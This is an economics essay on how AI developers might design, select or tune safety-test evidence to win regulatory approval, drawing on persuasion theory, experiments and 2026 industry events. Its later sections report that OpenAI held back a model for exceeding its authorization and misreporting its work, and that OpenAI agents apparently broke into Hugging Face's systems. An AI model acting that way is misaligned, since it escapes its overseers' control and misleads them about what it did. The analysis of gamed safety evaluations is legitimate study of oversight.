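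Suppose a regulator can block a model, allow a limited release or allow a full one, which are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the company respectively. The regulator allows a limited release if it is at least a third sure that the model is safe, and a full one if it is at least two-thirds sure. Of every 100 models, 20 are safe. The company's best public test gives a good result for all 20 and for 40 of the dangerous ones, so the regulator is a third sure that any one of these 60 is safe and allows them a limited release. The company gets an average of 1.2 per model.

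Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the company can run one more test in private. After a good public result, it would run a conclusive test and publish the result only if the model was safe, which would turn the limited release into a full one. The regulator knows this, so when it sees no second result, it suspects that the company ran the test and the model failed. Its confidence that the model is safe falls from a third to 20%, and it blocks the release. Dai and colleagues showed that the company can't get 1.2 in any equilibrium of this game. The possibility of a private test makes the company worse off.

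When the regulator can only block or allow a release, the company has no such temptation, because under its best rule it would gain nothing from a further test after either message. The company can therefore still get 78% of its models released, however many private tests the regulator suspects it of running.

The two papers differ partly in what the regulator may believe after seeing unexpected evidence. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, the regulator may respond to an unexpected proof of safety as though it were bad news, which removes the sender's temptation to produce one. Dai and colleagues require the regulator to believe any proof it sees, which seems more realistic for a regulator that can check the evidence. When Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement, the condition they need for a sender that cares only about the regulator's decision is equivalent to Dai and colleagues'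 condition.

The sender faces this difficulty only if the audience is unsure how many tests the sender can run. If the regulator knew that the company could run exactly three more tests, the company could run three that were bound to be uninformative and prove that it had hidden nothing by publishing them all. If the regulator was almost certain of the number, the company could still come close to its best result.

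But if there is no upper limit on the number of tests the company might have run, Dai and colleagues found that the game also has an equilibrium in which the company discloses everything. The regulator assumes the worst that the evidence allows, so only proof helps the company. In the running example, this cuts the regulator's average loss from 1 to 0.3. The theory doesn't predict which equilibrium will occur, but a regulator with a reputation for assuming the worst would have a better chance of getting full disclosure.

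### Stopping when the results look good

A company that publishes everything can still choose when to stop. Brocas and Carrillo's sender had to stop at a lead of two clean results, which left the regulator's probability of danger at 0.045. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) let evidence arrive continuously, so the company can stop as soon as that probability falls to 0.1. Their company pays for its research and gives up if the results get bad enough. As research becomes cheaper and the company more patient, the outcome approaches the best all-clear under commitment. The company doesn't need to commit to a test, because at every point it wants to follow the plan it would have promised.

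A reader who sees the whole record and updates by Bayes' rule should not discount the evidence for this kind of stopping. A lead of two clean results has a likelihood ratio of 1/9 whether the company planned exactly two tests or would have continued until it got that lead. But a reader who takes the pass rate as an estimate of how the model will behave will be too optimistic. A dangerous model gives a clean result only a quarter of the time, yet every dangerous model that reaches a lead of two has more clean results than bad ones.

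The record must also be complete, because if the company can discard a bad run and start again, any model will eventually produce two clean results in a row. A regulator that sees only the last two tests from a company with unlimited time learns nothing from them and should go back to 0.3.

Henry and Ottaviani also compared arrangements that give the audience more power, and matched them to the history of drug regulation in the United States. Early in the twentieth century, a drug company could stop testing and start selling whenever it chose. A 1938 law, passed after a toxic medicine killed about 106 people, let the regulator ask for more evidence. After 1962, the regulator could also set standards before research began. If research is free and nobody minds waiting, a regulator that can set its standard in advance learns the full truth.

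When research is costly, a demanding regulator discourages the company from testing at all. A regulator that can commit to a standard in advance therefore chooses a lower one than a regulator that waits until it is satisfied. If the costs are high enough, society can be better off letting the company decide when to stop testing, because the regulator ignores both the cost of research and the company's gain from approval.

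### Choosing the test and the sample

A company often knows something about its product before any official test, and its choice of test can reveal what it knows. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (Jiang, 2024) studies a sender who has private information and pays for a public test. If good news is not much more expensive to produce than bad news, more confident senders choose more informative tests, so the choice reveals their private information. This condition may hold in drug trials, where the company pays for further treatment if a patient does not recover. In that case, an easy test is a reason to doubt a company that could have chosen a harder one.

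If good news costs much more than bad news, a confident sender has less reason to choose a demanding test, because it expects to pay for a lot of good news. Confident and doubtful senders may then choose the same test, and the audience can learn less than it would from a sender with no private information. Jiang's example of costly good news is a start-up that pays its engineers a bonus for each feature that works in the prototype.

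Even a suitable test can mislead if the company picks the cases, a practice that Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen have modelled. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in one task in ten and a safe model never does. If the regulator sees 20 tasks drawn at random, a dangerous model behaves well in all of them 12% of the time, and a clean record lowers the probability of danger from 30% to 5%. If the company instead runs 40 tasks, pairs them up and shows the regulator only the better result from each pair, a dangerous model misbehaves on both tasks in a pair only one time in 100, so it shows a clean record 82% of the time. A clean record then lowers the probability of danger only to 26%.

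The company could get the same effect without discarding anything by choosing tasks in which a dangerous model misbehaves only one time in 100. The record looks identical in all three situations, so the reader needs to know how the company chose the tasks it reported. If the reader knows this, a larger sample can make up for the selection. The regulator would accept 13 clean tasks drawn at random but would need 135 if the company had picked the better of each pair.

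### Tuning the product to the test

The company can also leave the test alone and change what goes into it. In a 2022 paper, Perez-Richet and Skreta studied an agent who can pay to falsify a test's inputs. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) reports their finding that the best test sets its pass mark above the true standard, so that even a qualified agent has to make some effort to pass. They call this "productive falsification".

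Suppose models have true safety scores between 0 and 100, and the regulator wants to allow the release of only those with at least 60. A release is worth 15 to a company and each faked point costs it 1, so it will fake up to 15 points to pass. If the pass mark is 60, every model with a true score of 45 or more will pass. If the regulator raises the mark to 75, only models with a true score of at least 60 will pass, as it wanted. But companies whose models have true scores between 60 and 75 must then spend money on faking points, even though their models meet the regulator's standard. A company that refused to fake points could not release a model with a true score of 65.

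In this example, the amount to subtract depends on how close the score is to the pass mark. If the pass mark is 60, a model that scores 70 had no need to fake, so a reader can treat 70 as its true score. A model that scores exactly 60 could have a true score anywhere from 45 to 60, or about 52 on average if the scores are evenly spread. A cluster of results at the pass mark is therefore a sign of faking. If faking has no downside, every model passes and the reader should ignore the result.

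A regulator that tests more intensively may only make faking more attractive. In *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026), a principal keeps an agent on probation and chooses a new test at each moment. After seeing the test, a bad agent can spend resources to produce the evidence that a good one would. To deter this faking, the principal must limit how much it learns at a time. It ends up either making the right decision after a harmful delay or deciding at once and risking a mistake.

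Changes that look like tuning to a test can also be real improvements. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* compares agents that manipulate their results with agents that invest in what the test measures, and finds that this difference can determine whether the examiner should give tests in sequence or all at once. A company that trains its model on the exact questions in a safety test raises the score without making the model safer, so the reader should discount the increase. No discount is needed if the only way to raise the score is to make the model safer.

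## How senders and audiences behave in experiments and in past cases

In theory, both sides have a difficult task. The sender has to find the weakest all-clear that the audience will still believe, and the audience has to allow for everything the sender chose not to show. Economists have given both tasks to volunteers, many of them students, in games played for small sums. In these games the experimenter knows the true state, the rule the sender announced and the message the sender then sent, whereas outsiders rarely know all three about a company.

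### Senders who can bind themselves

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) turned the prosecutor's problem into a game with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn at random, while the sender earns $2 whenever the guess is red. If a red ball stands for a safe model and a guess of red for a release, the prior probability of danger is 2/3 and the action threshold is 1/2. The formula for q then gives 1/2, so a sender who can commit does best by saying "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones. A rational receiver then guesses red two times in three, instead of never.

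Senders first announced how often they would send each message for each colour. They then saw the ball and could secretly change the plan for that colour. The sender's credibility, x, was the probability that the message came from the announced plan rather than the changed one. It was 20%, 80% or 100%, and both players knew it. In half of the sessions, senders could say "red", say "blue" or leave the message blank, whatever the ball's colour. In the other half, they could only name the true colour or leave the message blank, like a company that can withhold a result but not fake one. The 384 players, all New York University undergraduates, kept the same role for 25 paid rounds with randomly changing partners. The analysis covers the last ten rounds.

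The table shows how informative the senders' rules were, measured by the correlation between the ball's colour and a perfectly rational receiver's guess. A correlation of 0 means the messages are useless, and 1 means they reveal everything.

| Credibility | Free messages: theory | Free messages: observed | No false messages: theory | No false messages: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
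| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

As the theory predicts, credibility makes free messages more informative because the receiver has a reason to believe them. It makes checkable messages less informative because a sender who can promise in advance to leave some messages blank can hide blue balls among red ones.

Senders also broke their promises when they could. With free messages and a credibility of 80%, the announced plans scored 0.43 on this measure and the secretly revised ones 0.02. Receivers seem to have expected this. When the announced plan always applied, receivers were about 40 percentage points more likely to guess red if the ball was more likely than not to be red under that plan. When the plan applied only one time in five, the difference was 6 points.

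The theory predicts the size of these effects less accurately. With free messages and a credibility of 80%, 46% of senders' strategies were close to the best rule, but 30% sent the message "red" for every ball, even in the announced plan. Fréchette and colleagues call this commitment blindness, because these senders behaved as if they could not bind themselves. This hurt them, since a receiver who knows that every ball gets the message "red" should guess blue.

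With checkable messages, the same mistake helps the receiver. A third of the strategies in that setting named every red ball and left the message blank for every blue one, so the receiver could always tell the color. Commitment blindness is probably the main reason full commitment produced a score of 0.77 in one setting and 0.34 in the other, when the theory predicts 0.50 in both. A statistical model that includes senders with this blindness and allows for random mistakes reproduces 70% to 80% of the gap.

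Receivers didn't follow Bayes' rule exactly either. They became more likely to guess red as the evidence for red grew, but without the sharp jump at 50% that the theory assumes. The textbook rule works poorly against such an audience because it leaves receivers exactly at the threshold, where they hesitate. Given how receivers behaved, the most profitable rule with free messages would have scored 0.60 for informativeness, by saying "red" for about 37% of blue balls instead of the textbook 50%. An audience that hesitates near its threshold can therefore get a more informative all-clear, but only if the sender notices the hesitation. On average, the senders in this experiment gave less information than the textbook rule would have.

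Real audiences may also reject an all-clear because it seems unfair. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) describes an experiment by Au and Li (2018) in which receivers punished senders who tried to take too much of the gain. In theory, the sender's best rule takes all of the gain, so such an audience would sometimes refuse even when it had nothing to gain by refusing.

When senders can't commit and nobody can check their messages, the theory predicts that the audience will ignore a sender who always wants the same thing. In earlier experiments, people were more trusting than that. Fréchette and colleagues report that Forsythe and others (1999) added free talk to a market in which the theory predicts no trade with or without it. The talk led to more trade, partly because buyers believed too much of it. In Cai and Wang's (2006) game, where the two sides' interests partly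 agreed, senders revealed more than the theory predicts and receivers trusted them more than they should have. A bare assurance can therefore persuade people even when, in theory, it should carry no information.

### What audiences make of silence

The theory of unravelling predicts that a sender with checkable evidence will show all of it, because the audience takes silence as the worst news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple sender-receiver game. Senders showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out.

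A regulator can lose a lot by making this mistake. Suppose its prior probability of danger is 0.05 and its losses are those of the running example, so it allows releases by default. It knows that the company has run a perfectly accurate test, and the company publishes only clean results. If the regulator treats silence as proof of danger, it blocks the dangerous 5% of models and has an average loss of 0.05. If it treats silence as uninformative, it allows every release and has an average loss of 0.5. It won't get the repeated feedback that might correct the mistake if the harms are rare or slow to appear.

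Audiences also have trouble interpreting silence when a sender discloses one thing but not another. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes than when they could disclose only one, because they expected receivers to be suspicious of a sender who revealed just one of the two. But receivers did not become more sceptical. They failed to see that a sender's choice to reveal one attribute is evidence about the other. A firm that publishes a detailed report on one danger and nothing on a second might therefore gain undeserved trust on the second.

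### Showing the best results from a larger pool

An audience is less likely to notice a problem if nothing seems to be missing. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran a game in which an urn is equally likely to be red or yellow. Each ball in the urn has a letter from A to D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls are A's and 10% are D's, and in the yellow urn it is the other way round. The sender sees the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it, and may show the receiver some of those balls but can't change their letters. The receiver then estimates how likely the urn is to be red. The sender earns more the higher the estimate is, while the receiver does best by being accurate.

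The game had six versions. The sender could show at most one ball or at most three, and the pool held either no more balls than that limit, 10 balls, or 50 balls. Both players knew the size of the pool. Each of the 414 students played 30 rounds of a single version, and the analysis covers the last 15.

In this game, the meaning of three A's depends almost entirely on the pool's size. The table assumes the sender always shows the best balls available.

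| Balls the sender could choose from | Chance of having three A's, red urn | Chance of having three A's, yellow urn | Probability that the urn is red after three A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 7% | 93% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 89% | 53% |

Some selection by the sender can help the receiver. The predicted correlation between the urn's colour and a rational receiver's answer is 0.70 when the sender has three balls and shows them all, but 0.85 when the sender picks the best three of ten. Ten draws contain more information than three, and a sender who can't show three A's from ten balls gives the receiver strong evidence that the urn is yellow. With 50 balls to choose from, the correlation falls to 0.24 because nearly every sender can find three A's.

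Senders mostly behaved as predicted. When they could not choose among balls, they hid many of the bad ones. Those with a single ball showed it 66% of the time, although the theory predicts at least 78%. With a pool of 10 or 50, they showed 95% to 100% of the balls they were allowed to, so receivers had little silence to be suspicious of. The larger pools let them show better letters. If an A counts as 4 and a D as 1, the balls shown by senders who could show three averaged 2.27 with a pool of three, 3.24 with 10 and 3.54 with 50.

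Contrary to the theory, a minority of senders showed their best balls only when the urn was red, although they would have earned more by also showing them when it was yellow. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception averse. A sender with 50 balls from a yellow urn has at least one A 99.5% of the time, so senders who could show one ball should have averaged 4.00 on the letter scale, but they averaged 3.61. Messages were therefore more informative than predicted, especially with a large pool.

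Receivers partly understood this. They correctly trusted the same letters less when the pool was larger, but they were too optimistic in every version. They did well when the sender had selected nothing, and made mistakes of about the same size whether balls were hidden or hand-picked. Hand-picking did more harm overall because it was much more common. A second design, with different states and signals, led to very similar conclusions where the two are comparable.

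The receivers in this experiment had advantages that most audiences lack. They knew exactly how many balls the sender could choose from, and after every round they saw the whole pool and the urn's colour. A regulator usually has to guess how many tests a company ran and may never learn the truth about a particular product. Professional regulators have more experience and more at stake than students do, so they may make smaller errors, but the experiments give no direct evidence of this.

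### Choosing where to test

A sender can also select evidence before collecting it, by choosing where to run the test. In the experiment by Degan and colleagues, a project consists of two bins, each equally likely to be all red or all blue. A red bin is worth 50 points and a blue bin is worth nothing. One player, the researcher, chooses which bin to open. The other, the evaluator, sees its colour and either accepts the project or keeps a fixed income of 10, 40 or 70 points. The researcher gains only if the evaluator accepts. In half of the rounds, the researcher secretly learns the colour of one bin before choosing.

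A researcher who knows the color of one bin should open that bin if it is red and the other one if it is blue. A red result then comes up three-quarters of the time instead of half, and the expected value of a project with a red result falls from 75 points to 67. A blue result now means that both bins are blue. The table gives the predictions for a rational evaluator, whose gain is the average number of points above the fixed income.

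| Evaluator's fixed income | Projects accepted, random bin | Projects accepted, chosen bin | Evaluator's gain, random bin | Evaluator's gain, chosen bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 75% | 40 | 42.5 |
| 40 | 50% | 75% | 17.5 | 20 |
| 70 | 50% | 0% | 2.5 | 0 |

According to the theory, the researcher's secret knowledge helps an evaluator who is inclined to accept, because a blue result becomes conclusive. It hurts a cautious evaluator, who can no longer trust a red result. It also hurts the researcher, who can't get any project accepted at an income of 70.

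The 18 researchers followed the predicted strategy 83.9% of the time, and a third of them never departed from it. Evaluators followed the theory less closely. Researchers gained from their secret knowledge at every level of income, including the two where the theory predicted a loss. At an income of 70, this gain would be expected if many evaluators took a red result at face value. Such an evaluator would accept 75% of projects and earn 2.5 points less on average than one who refused them all. The evaluators' own gains and losses mostly went in the predicted direction, and the cautious evaluators lost.

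Another 18 evaluators played against a computer that always followed the predicted strategy. They earned $23.72, about as much as the $25.39 earned by those who faced people, which gives no sign that kindness to a human partner caused the mistakes. The samples are small, though, and only one session used the computer.

### Design, error or bad luck

An experimenter can look up why a sender gave a false all-clear. Outside the laboratory, people usually see only that someone called a product or place safe and that harm followed. The sender may have designed the all-clear to cover some dangerous cases, or may have tried to be accurate and made a mistake. The all-clear may also have been a fair statement that the risk was small, even though harm followed.

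Suppose three companies each submit models to the regulator in the running example. The first follows the sender's best rule. The second wants to tell the truth, but its test is right only nine times in ten, whether the model is dangerous or safe. The third has a perfect test and reports the results honestly, but one in 100 of the models it clears does harm for a reason no test could have revealed.

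| Company | Cleared models that do harm | Alarms about safe models, as a share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Designs its all-clear | 10% | 0% |
| Makes honest mistakes | 4.5% | 21% |
| Has bad luck | 1% | 0% |

If the regulator initially thought the three explanations equally likely, one cleared model that proved harmful would raise the probability of design to 64%, with honest mistakes at 29% and bad luck at 6%. If it had initially put design at 10% and split the rest equally between the other two, the same event would leave design at 29% and honest mistakes at 59%. A single false all-clear therefore changes the regulator's opinion, but what the regulator concludes still depends mostly on what it believed before.

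A longer record helps more in ruling out bad luck than in telling design from honest mistakes. If five of a company's 50 cleared models do harm, the record supports design more than 1,000 times as strongly as bad luck, but less than four times as strongly as honest mistakes. Alarms are better evidence for telling design from mistakes, because a company that designs its all-clear never raises an alarm about a safe model, whereas honest mistakes include false alarms as well as false all-clears. Ten alarms that all prove justified would favour design over mistakes by about ten to one. However, a regulator that blocks a model after an alarm may never find out whether the model was dangerous.

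An honest company's tests can also err in only one direction. If they miss dangers that appear only in tasks lasting several days, the company's record looks the same whether it left those tasks out on purpose or never thought of them. The dangers it missed can help distinguish the two cases. A company that deliberately designs its all-clear to hide dangers will choose those that gain it the most when hidden, relative to what the audience loses. There is no reason to expect honest mistakes to follow its profits in this way. Documents showing what the company knew when it chose its tests would be better evidence.

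Bad luck is hardest to rule out when an all-clear concerns a rare event. Suppose officials tell a town that the chance of a flood this week is one in 1,000 and that nobody needs to leave, and the flood comes. If the true chance might instead have been one in 100, the flood multiplies the odds of that figure, relative to the officials' figure, by ten. About 254 weeks without a flood, nearly five years, would be equally strong evidence for the officials' figure. Even if the true chance was one in 100, the flood doesn't show whether the officials played down the danger or misjudged it.

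Showing that a sender deliberately designed its signal doesn't prove that the sender is biased. In Goldstein and Leitner's model, a bank regulator hides some results on purpose because publishing them would stop banks from insuring one another.

### Cases outside the laboratory

The clearest field evidence comes from many similar cases, where mistakes and luck should average out. Fréchette and colleagues cite two studies that found unravelling fails in practice, Mathios (2000) on food nutrition labels and Jin and Leslie (2003) on restaurant hygiene grade cards. A restaurant with a poor grade wants customers, and it can hide the grade by showing nothing if some restaurants with good grades don't bother to show theirs. Concealment explains the missing card better than error does, because the owner knows the grade.

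Selection from a larger pool also occurs outside the laboratory. Farina and colleagues cite Koehler and Mercer's (2009) finding that mutual fund companies selectively advertise their better-performing funds. The company wants investors' money, and investors have to decide whether it would be safe in the fund. If a company has 20 funds, each with an even chance of beating the market in any year, the chance that at least one has beaten it five years running is 47%. An advertisement for that fund can be true but give investors almost no information about its managers, and no sign that the other 19 funds were left out.

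In tests of Opower, an energy conservation programme, the sponsoring company chose the first ten sites. According to Degan and colleagues, Allcott (2015) found that these sites significantly overstated the average effect at the next 101. The company would have wanted a strong result to show anyone deciding whether to adopt the programme. The comparison doesn't show why it chose those sites, though, and it might have started where the programme was easiest to run. No danger was involved, but an all-clear based on ten hand-picked sites would mislead in the same way.

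The credit ratings described earlier are closer to an all-clear. Investors had to decide whether a slice of debt was safe enough to buy, and they couldn't see which slices the agency's own model would have put below AAA. The AAA slices were too large on average, whereas random errors would have made some too large and others too small. This is stronger evidence against random mistakes and bad luck than for a plan, because a consistent error, such as a shared belief that the model was too strict, could also have produced this result.

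In some cases, the evidence that an all-clear was deliberate comes from documents about a particular sender. Degan and colleagues cite a 2016 historical study by Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, which found that the sugar industry's funding of nutrition research had diverted blame for heart disease from sugar to fat. The all-clear was about sugar's effect on the heart, and the industry gained if people kept eating sugar. Mistakes or bad luck would not naturally move blame away from the funder's own product. Legal filings about GSK's antidepressant Paxil also point to a deliberate all-clear, since they allege that the company concealed the danger while doctors and patients were deciding whether to use the drug.

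The Vioxx case is harder to classify. Merck gained from sales, and patients and doctors had to decide whether to use the painkiller. The study that found a significantly higher risk of heart attack doesn't show whether Merck had deliberately avoided a follow-up trial, had misread its early results, or had run early trials that looked good by chance.

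## Whether AI developers prefer reassurance

The company in the running example wants its model released whether or not the model is dangerous. Real AI developers also have a great deal of money at stake in their releases, but some have told the public that their products could be catastrophic, and in September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release.

### What a release is worth

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The sale raised a record $93.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Five days after trading began, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, roughly 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months. At that price, investors are paying mostly for future growth. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan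 Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private and expects to list its shares in 2027. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, reported that the company had raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion.

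Both companies have also promised to spend far more than they now earn. Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, by a Wall Street Journal count that Mowshowitz quotes, and it can't cancel most of those contracts. OpenAI's payment obligations up to 2030 total $750 billion. onvista's *OpenAI* (2026) calculates that its revenue would have to grow by 40% a year to total about that much over the same period. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors slower growth could leave it short of cash, because most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models while many of its costs are fixed.

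A developer's growth depends on customers preferring its model to a rival's. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly because customers disliked several of its models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI claimed the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. A developer that holds a model back for safety can therefore lose customers to one that does not.

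A dangerous release can cost the developer money too, which the running example leaves out. Suppose a release is worth 1 to the company, but the company loses 5 if the model is dangerous. With a perfect test, the company would voluntarily hold back every dangerous model and have no reason to mislead the regulator. The two disagree only when the evidence is unclear. The company wants a release whenever the probability of danger is below 1/5, while the regulator wants one only at 1/10 or less. The three-in-four test from earlier leaves the probability at 0.125 after a clean result, so the company would want to release that model and the regulator would want to block it.

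The gap between the company's limit and the regulator's grows with the size of the harm, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Suppose the harm is 1,000 and the company is worth 50. The company would then accept a 2% probability of danger, 20 times the regulator's limit of 0.1%. For ordinary failures, the company's limit was twice the regulator's.

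### Warnings and held-back models

OpenAI grades the dangerous abilities of its models, and Critical is the highest grade. On 1 September 2026, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach Critical for cyberattacks, and two days later it began a limited roll-out. OpenAI told the public that Astra had a dangerous ability but that its safeguards made a limited release acceptable. This was an all-clear that included a warning, rather than an alarm in the sense used so far, because OpenAI didn't want anyone to block the release.

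Later that month OpenAI did hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. It said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off their internet access.

Holding back GPT-6.1 is better evidence against a pure preference for reassurance than the Critical grade is, because it cost OpenAI something. The cost was probably modest. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so the delay was at most about seven weeks, and customers could use the older models in the meantime. A company that cared only about sales might also have held GPT-6.1 back, since few businesses would want to pay for an agent that goes beyond its instructions and misreports its work.

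Outsiders can't easily tell which of these reasons mattered most. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how the company had made it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, and added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

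The hold did not lead to a less capable successor. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI also graded GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, and it was the first model OpenAI released outside the company with a High grade for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI. OpenAI says the difference was the strength of the safeguards.

A week after that release, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported the views of more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to keep such models in-house, and others wanted training of new ones to stop. Researchers also told Axios they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

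An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that Axios published no response from executives to the specific charge about profits, although Anthropic's remark comes close to one.

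The sources were anonymous, so readers can't check how representative they are. What they described is also consistent with the company being cautious, since it had not released the models. The fear about executives concerns a decision nobody had yet made, but it does show that people with access to the evidence expect the company's interest to conflict with the public's, as a reassurance bias would require.

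### The claim that warnings are promotion

Some people think AI developers gain from frightening the public. Uljan Sharka, chief executive of the Italian-founded AI company Domyn, told VandeHei (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic are lying about safety (*Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*). He thinks that the technology has stopped improving, that the labs train their models to behave in frightening ways, and that the talk of doom props up their valuations before they list their shares. He also thinks the labs want to cause a delay to give themselves time to build something as good as they have advertised.

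Sharka sells a product that competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so he has a motive of his own. The two companies answered that their fears are real and come from private tests on models he has never seen. People outside the companies can't verify that answer because they can't check the tests.

Better evidence against him comes from events that the labs did not control. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in to its systems four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI could hardly have staged this as promotion. The claim that progress has stopped also looks weak. Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems, and that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150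 years. None of this shows that every warning is sincere, since a company can exaggerate a real danger.

The timing doesn't fit Sharka's theory well either. If warnings raise valuations before a listing, the company closest to its listing should warn the most. In early September Anthropic was about to publish its prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public, while OpenAI was at an earlier stage. Yet Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) found OpenAI more sober. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, whereas Anthropic advertised 85% fewer interruptions on medical and biological questions. This comparison covers only two companies in one week, and Anthropic's prospectus turned out to contain many warnings.

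A milder charge is that developers want rules that suit them. Barez worried that companies might capture the regulation that follows a pause "for their benefit". Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change he sees, and that governments should lead. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators even if others don't, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

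A company that wanted to protect its lead would like a rule that binds its rivals, but so would one that sincerely feared the technology and expected a less careful rival to overtake it if it slowed down alone. The details of a proposed rule are better evidence of motive than the call for one, because a rule written to protect the leaders would put most of its burden on smaller competitors.

Developers also make this accusation against each other. When OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang argued that humans must keep control of AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed some of their messaging as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", according to Business Standard. Employees face the same suspicion. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September with a public warning, felt he had to say that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt", according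 to The State of AI. A resignation is harder to dismiss than a company statement because the person gives up a job.

### Reading an alarm from a sender with mixed motives

Under the company's best rule in the running example, an alarm proves danger, because all 20 models that get one are dangerous. If the company sometimes gains from alarms as well, some safe models will get one too. Suppose 20% of the 63 safe models do, or 12.6 on average. The probability of danger after an alarm is then 20 / 32.6, or 61%.

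The table shows how the meaning of both messages depends on the share of safe models that trigger an alarm, assuming the company still clears seven dangerous models.

| Safe models that draw an alarm | Probability of danger after an alarm | Probability of danger after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 2% | 94% | 10.2% |
| 20% | 61% | 12.2% |
| 50% | 39% | 18% |
| 74% | 30% | 30% |

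At 74% the company alarms the regulator about safe and dangerous models equally often, so neither message carries any information.

False alarms also make the all-clear less reliable. If the company warns about 20% of safe models, an all-clear leaves a 12.2% probability of danger, so the regulator blocks the cleared models too. To get the all-clear accepted, the company would have to clear no more than 5.6 dangerous models instead of seven. It would then get 56 of 90 models released, compared with 70 if it never raised a false alarm. The company therefore gives up a lot by using warnings about safe models as promotion when a regulator can and will block what it warns about, but much less when nobody acts on the warnings.

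In this example, a regulator that hears an alarm should block the model however often the company exaggerates, because it would have blocked the model anyway. Exaggeration matters more when the regulator allows releases by default. Suppose the prior probability of danger is 5% and the company still raises an alarm for 74% of dangerous models. If it also raises one for 20% of safe models, the probability of danger after an alarm is 16%, and the regulator should act. If it raises one for more than about 35% of safe models, that probability falls below 10%, and the regulator should ignore the alarm. If regulators believed Sharka's accusation, they would ignore a sincere warning for the same reason.

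The reader therefore needs to ask how often a company would send the same message about a safe model, which depends on how much the company loses by sending it. A company loses little by giving a worried interview, but it loses sales by shelving a model, so it would rarely shelve one for publicity. For a shelved model, the 2% row may therefore be closer to the truth than the 20% one, though companies also shelve models that are merely poor products, which raises the figure again. An alarm deserves the most weight when it comes with evidence of a specific danger and a delay that hurts the company.

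### Several audiences for one statement

A regulator can block a release, a customer can refuse to buy the model, and an investor can refuse to buy the shares. The same public statement reaches all three, and a company may want to reassure one while alarming another. Suppose an alarm about a safe model prevents its release but also makes investors think the model is unusually powerful. The company will raise the alarm if the gain in its share price is worth more than the release. If this is true of one safe model in five, the result is the 20% in the table.

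A Critical grade for cyberattacks means danger to a regulator, but a security firm that wants to find holes in its own software may take it as a recommendation. Anthropic's promise of 85% fewer interruptions reassures customers whose work the safeguards kept stopping, but it could worry a regulator who wants to know what the safeguards no longer catch.

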